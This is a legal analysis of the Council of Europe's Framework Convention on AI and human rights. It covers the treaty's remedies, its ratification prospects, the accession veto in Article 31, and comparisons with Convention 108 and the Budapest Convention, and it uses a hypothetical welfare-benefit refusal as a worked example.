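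Article 34 allows only federal states to make a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself. No government can therefore ratify the Convention and leave out, for instance, the articles on remedies. This is a strength, although the qualifications in the text reduce the need for reservations. For example, a state that dislikes Article 12 can decide that few measures are "appropriate". A Party can also leave the Convention under Article 35 with three to four months' notice.

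### A refused welfare claim

Suppose a welfare office in a country where the Convention is in force has bought an AI system to score applications for housing benefit. The system gives a low score to a woman with no other income. An official accepts the score, and the office refuses her claim.

The Convention covers the office's use of the system because the office is a public authority. Before the office began using it, national measures under Article 16 should have ensured that someone assessed and documented the risks. The Explanatory Report lists welfare benefits among the areas where harm from AI could turn into human rights violations. National law determines whether the office, the supplier or a regulator carries out the assessment, and whether the claimant may see it.

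The claimant may never learn that the office used AI unless national law requires the refusal letter to mention it. Article 15(2) concerns people who interact with an AI system, which probably covers a chatbot on the office's website but not a program that scores her form out of sight. Article 14(2) requires states to pass on information to affected people only "where appropriate and applicable", and Stoyanova finds no clear obligation to disclose that an authority has used AI.

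If she does find out, she has to connect the refusal to a human right. She might rely on the ban on discrimination, or on the right to social security in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights if her state has ratified it. Losing her only means of paying the rent looks like a significant effect, but the state decides what counts as significant, and also when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. It could hardly deny that the system did so if the official merely accepted the score. It would have a better case for denying it if he had read the whole file and reached his own conclusion.

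She could then ask for enough information to contest the refusal, such as the factors behind her score. The supplier might object that these are trade secrets, and the Explanatory Report lets states weigh that interest against hers. She could also ask for a different official to review the decision. The commentary supports this request, but Article 15(1) grants safeguards "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", so the form of any review again depends on her country.

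Article 14(2)(c) obliges the state to give her an effective way to complain to "competent authorities" but does not name those authorities. She might go to a welfare tribunal, an ombudsman, a data protection authority or the body the state has designated under Article 26. National law determines whether that body can overturn the refusal or only criticise it, and whether she can rely on the Convention in court. In the United Kingdom, for example, a treaty gives people no enforceable rights until Parliament writes it into domestic law.

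If all of this fails, she cannot take her case to the Conference of the Parties. In a Council of Europe member state, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The court would decide whether the refusal violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and it might consult the AI Convention to reach its decision. A claimant in Canada or Japan would have no international human rights court to turn to.

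## The case for a baseline with global reach, and the precedent of Convention 108

Defenders of the Convention argue that Canada and Japan would probably not have signed a treaty that let someone whose claim was refused take them to an international court. They accept that the Convention's duties are general, but say that countries with very different laws could not have agreed on anything more detailed. In their view, a minimum standard that many states accept would be worth more than strict rules that bind only European states.

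### The argument for broad principles

When the United States signed the Convention in September 2024, the US State Department (2024) called it a "shared baseline for rights-respecting AI activities by governments". Rotenberg, writing in May 2025, quotes a similar statement from the department that the treaty "defines a baseline in international law". A baseline here is a legal minimum, since Article 22 allows each Party to give people more protection than the treaty requires. Both statements concern only what governments do with AI, while Rotenberg's own defence of the treaty also covers the private sector.

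The two men who have chaired the CAI give the fullest reasoning. Thomas Schneider, who chaired it during the negotiations, wanted rules that were "binding yet flexible", as Hoxtell quotes him, so that states could fit them into their own legal systems. His successor, Mario Hernández Ramos, explains that once the Council of Europe had invited eleven non-member states to negotiate, the Europeans could not expect those states to give up their legal traditions. He names two European doctrines that those traditions lacked: proportionality, and the idea that human rights also govern relations between private parties. The negotiators therefore looked for common ground and wrote it down as principles that each state could develop at home.

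This explanation fits much of the text but is overstated on proportionality. Canadian courts have used a proportionality test for limits on constitutional rights since the Supreme Court's Oakes judgment of 1986, and Israel's Supreme Court uses one too. Such a test fits American constitutional law less well. Differences between legal systems therefore only partly explain why the negotiators removed the Zero Draft's test of necessity and proportionality for public-sector AI, and some governments may not have wanted the test.

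Defenders also expect broad principles to last. Hoxtell agrees, because the treaty regulates activities and their effects and can therefore cover new kinds of AI without an amendment. By comparison, the EU had to amend the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, though that amendment mostly postponed deadlines and little of it dealt with what the technology can now do. A rule also lasts more easily if it requires little. Article 12, on promoting reliability "as appropriate", is unlikely ever to become outdated, but its durability does not show that it protects anyone.

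Hernández Ramos last argues that the compromise was much better than a failure, which would have left the main Western democracies with fragmented national laws. The CAI had to adopt the text by consensus, and the dispute over private companies nearly ended the negotiations before agreement was reached on the evening of the last day, 14 March 2024. He is right if the only other outcome was no treaty. A stricter treaty among European states was conceivable, but the United Kingdom supported the American position on companies and might have resisted that treaty too.

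Most of these defenders helped negotiate the treaty and are judging their own work. They are well placed to explain why the text is general, but their assessments of how well it will work are less reliable. Rotenberg was not a complete insider, however, as his Center for AI and Digital Policy protested in January 2023 against a decision to exclude civil society organisations from the drafting group.

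### Depth traded for breadth

Hoxtell says the negotiators mainly had to choose between depth (precise, prescriptive provisions) and breadth (a treaty acceptable to many states). The European Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few countries would join. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexibility. Civil society groups wanted enforceable rights but did not prevail.

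The EU had little to lose from this trade. Its negotiators knew that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the Convention, so a looser treaty would barely reduce protection for people in the EU. The loss could be greater in countries such as Albania, the United Kingdom or Canada, where the AI Act does not protect people from their own public authorities. A detailed treaty would have helped people in those countries most, if their governments had been willing to ratify it.

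Hoxtell calls the Convention an impressive achievement, though he expects the concessions to limit its effectiveness. He doubts that it will become the dominant global framework for AI, and warns that it could end up as a purely European instrument with little legitimacy elsewhere unless major countries outside Europe ratify it. In November 2025 he thought this outcome more likely than it had been when the negotiations began.

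### How much breadth the negotiators gained

Five states from outside Europe have signed: the United States, Israel, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. The other six non-members that negotiated the treaty (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) were still not listed in the Dutch Treaty Database in October 2026.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) cites the treaty's 21 signatures as evidence of its "global reach". Signatures are a fair measure of interest, but no state outside Europe has yet agreed to be bound. Bosnia and Herzegovina was the first state to ratify, on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The treaty still needs three more ratifications to enter into force, at least two of them from member states.

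China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, and few countries from the Global South took part. Hoxtell regards this as a gap in the treaty's legitimacy. Hernández Ramos describes the Convention as a universal standard but claims legitimacy for it only "across much of the Western world". A wider group of negotiators would not necessarily have produced a better treaty. Hoxtell doubts that United Nations efforts, which include governments with very different political values, will lead to meaningful AI regulation soon.

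The American position matters most for the treaty's reach. Rotenberg expected the United States to influence whether other countries outside the Council of Europe joined, as it had with the Council's cybercrime treaty. The strong American support he reported came from the Biden administration. The Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations".

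On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026). Agence Europe's *Marta Cartabia regrets withdrawal of United States* reports that the withdrawals covered 66 organisations, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) adds that he was open to working with other countries on cybersecurity and deepfakes.

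Helberg was talking about AI governance in general, and in October the Dutch register still listed the American signature, with no statement withdrawing it. But Hoxtell's judgement that ratification under President Trump is "highly unlikely" looks sound. A later president could take up the treaty again because a signature does not expire, though two-thirds of the Senate would normally have to agree.

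### How Article 31 lets other states in

Article 31 makes joining harder for states that did not help negotiate the Convention. Hernández Ramos reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana have become observers in the CAI, partly to prepare for joining. Brazil, for example, would have to wait until the treaty enters into force. The Committee of Ministers would then consult the Parties and could invite Brazil only if all of them consented. The Committee would also have to approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, with every Party that sits on it in favour. Brazil could then accede, and the treaty would bind it three to four months later.

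A single Party could therefore keep Brazil out without giving a reason. Article 31 gives this veto only to Parties, although a post on LexBlog attributes it to the "signatories". Bosnia and Herzegovina could block anyone as soon as the treaty was in force, but the United States would have to ratify it first.

Hoxtell describes the Convention as universally open, with any state able to become a full Party, though this depends on the existing Parties' agreement. The veto has some value because it can stop a government that uses AI for repression from joining a human rights treaty to improve its reputation. But Article 31 sets no test for a candidate's laws, so the Parties could admit a state with hardly any safeguards or reject a well-prepared one over an unrelated dispute.

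### What the Convention adds to existing law

Within the EU, the AI Act will supply most of the applicable rules. Under Article 27(2) of the Convention, Parties that belong to the EU apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, provided that they respect the Convention's object and purpose and apply it fully in their dealings with other Parties. Other Parties may do the same to the extent that EU rules bind them, as they could bind Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein through the European Economic Area. A job applicant in Spain who wanted to challenge a recruitment system would normally rely on the AI Act and the GDPR and might never need the Convention.

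The Convention may matter more to EU lawmakers. International agreements that the Union concludes bind its institutions and rank above ordinary EU legislation. Once the Convention is in force, EU courts will have to interpret the AI Act consistently with it as far as possible. If a future EU legislature repealed the Act, the Union would still have obligations to the other Parties under the treaty. Those obligations are general enough to leave lawmakers a lot of discretion. Abolishing all remedies for people harmed by AI would clearly be a breach, but a delay like the one the EU agreed in 2026 would be much harder to challenge.

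Countries without an AI law have more to gain. Hoxtell suggests that the treaty gives inexperienced governments a starting point without heavy administrative costs. Switzerland is the best example so far. The treaty does not yet bind it but is already influencing its legislation. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Convention and ordered a bill to make the necessary changes to national law. Participants at the Council of Europe's anniversary conference in Zurich in September 2026 discussed how the country would carry this out.

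Bosnia and Herzegovina is also outside the EU. Once the Convention is in force, its duties on risk assessment, independent oversight and reporting will apply there. These duties would be new in any country that has nothing similar. Technical help is a weaker reason to ratify, because even states that have not signed can use the HUDERIA risk assessment method.

According to Rotenberg, the State Department presented the Convention as matching existing American policy, including executive orders and guidance for federal agencies. If the treaty had been in force for the United States when President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI, the government would have had to meet its treaty obligations another way or withdraw. A treaty that only repeats current policy can therefore serve as a binding baseline when that policy changes, but only in states that have ratified it.

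### How Convention 108 gained influence

Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on personal data, is the main precedent for a slow start followed by wide influence. It opened for signature on 28 January 1981 and entered into force more than four and a half years later, on 1 October 1985. Rotenberg counts 46 member states and nine non-members that have ratified it. The AI Convention is a little over two years old, so its few ratifications do not yet make it a failure by the standard of Convention 108.

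Convention 108's principles were general too. Article 5, for example, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for an organisation's purpose in storing them. National legislation made such phrases enforceable. The United Kingdom passed its Data Protection Act 1984 partly so that it could ratify the convention. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive also drew on it, as the legal scholar Marten Breuer explains in *The Council of Europe as an AI Standard Setter* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

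The European Court of Human Rights also used Convention 108. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), it had to decide whether a card that the Swiss authorities had kept about a businessman in a security index concerned his "private life", which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The court interpreted the term broadly and pointed out that this matched Convention 108, which defines personal data as any information about an identifiable individual. This supports Stoyanova's argument that judges can make the AI Convention's principles more precise. However, Convention 108 gave the court a clear definition, whereas the AI Convention offers few equally exact rules on what people can demand.

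States strengthened the supervision of Convention 108 in later agreements. The original treaty set up a consultative committee that could make proposals and give opinions. A 2001 protocol added a requirement for independent national supervisory authorities. Under the modernised version, Convention 108+, the committee is to assess a candidate's level of data protection before the candidate joins and to review afterwards whether Parties comply. The AI Convention has neither check, though its Parties could add them by amendment.

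The history of Convention 108+ suggests this could take a long time. The protocol that creates it opened for signature in October 2018. To take effect, it needs ratification by every Party to Convention 108 or, under a fallback available since October 2023, by at least 38 of them. It still had fewer than 38 ratifications at the start of 2025. According to the Council of Europe, Moldova ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Council's lists of treaty actions for September, October and the first nine days of November show no further ratifications.

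### Where the comparison fails

Article 3 of Convention 108 has applied to both the public and private sectors from the start, though a Party could exclude particular categories of data files by declaration. The EU wanted a similar opt-out model for the AI Convention but did not get it. Convention 108 also lets individuals find out whether an organisation holds data about them and have mistakes corrected. The negotiators of the AI Convention removed most comparable rights from their early drafts.

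Article 4 of Convention 108 also requires a state to have measures in its domestic law by the time the treaty enters into force for it. The AI Convention does not require a state to have legislation ready, so a government could join with only non-binding guidance that people could not rely on in court.

Convention 108 gave states an economic reason to accept these demands. Article 12 generally prevents a Party from blocking transfers of personal data to another Party solely to protect privacy. A British firm that handled data from Germany or France therefore stood to benefit if the United Kingdom ratified. Countries outside Europe later had another incentive, because under the GDPR the European Commission should consider membership of Convention 108 when it decides whether data can flow freely to a country.

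The AI Convention offers no equivalent incentive. A software company in Uruguay that wants to sell a recruitment system in the EU must comply with the AI Act whether or not Uruguay ratifies the Convention. Ratification would give Uruguay a vote in the Conference of the Parties and perhaps a better reputation, which are weaker reasons to accept new obligations.

The two treaties also differ in their relationship with EU law. Convention 108 came fourteen years before the EU's directive and helped to shape it. Breuer describes how the influence later reversed, when the GDPR became the model for much of Convention 108+. In 2022 he predicted that the EU would try to align the AI treaty with the AI Act too, and the EU has since declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through that Act. The AI Convention is therefore unlikely to influence EU law as Convention 108 did, and its best chance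 of shaping new laws is in countries outside the EU.

Convention 108 spread slowly beyond the Council of Europe. Of the nine non-member parties Rotenberg counts, Russia ratified while it was still a member, and the other eight are all in Africa and Latin America. The first of these to join was Uruguay in 2013, almost 28 years after the treaty entered into force. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel never joined, but all four have signed the AI Convention, which would surpass Convention 108's reach if they ratified. If they do not, the precedent suggests gradual growth in Africa and Latin America, where Hoxtell reports that the CAI has concentrated its outreach.

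### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, has spread further. It opened for signature in 2001, the United States ratified it in 2006, and Rotenberg counted 76 Parties in 2025. Papua New Guinea, Seychelles and Kazakhstan joined in 2026. Hoxtell attributes its long life to its independence from particular technologies, which the AI Convention shares. But Parties to the Budapest Convention must criminalise specified acts, such as illegal access to computers, and they help one another obtain electronic evidence. Police forces need that help even when their governments disagree about human rights. Article 25 of the AI Convention provides mainly for cooperation and the exchange of information, so a state that stays outside loses much less.
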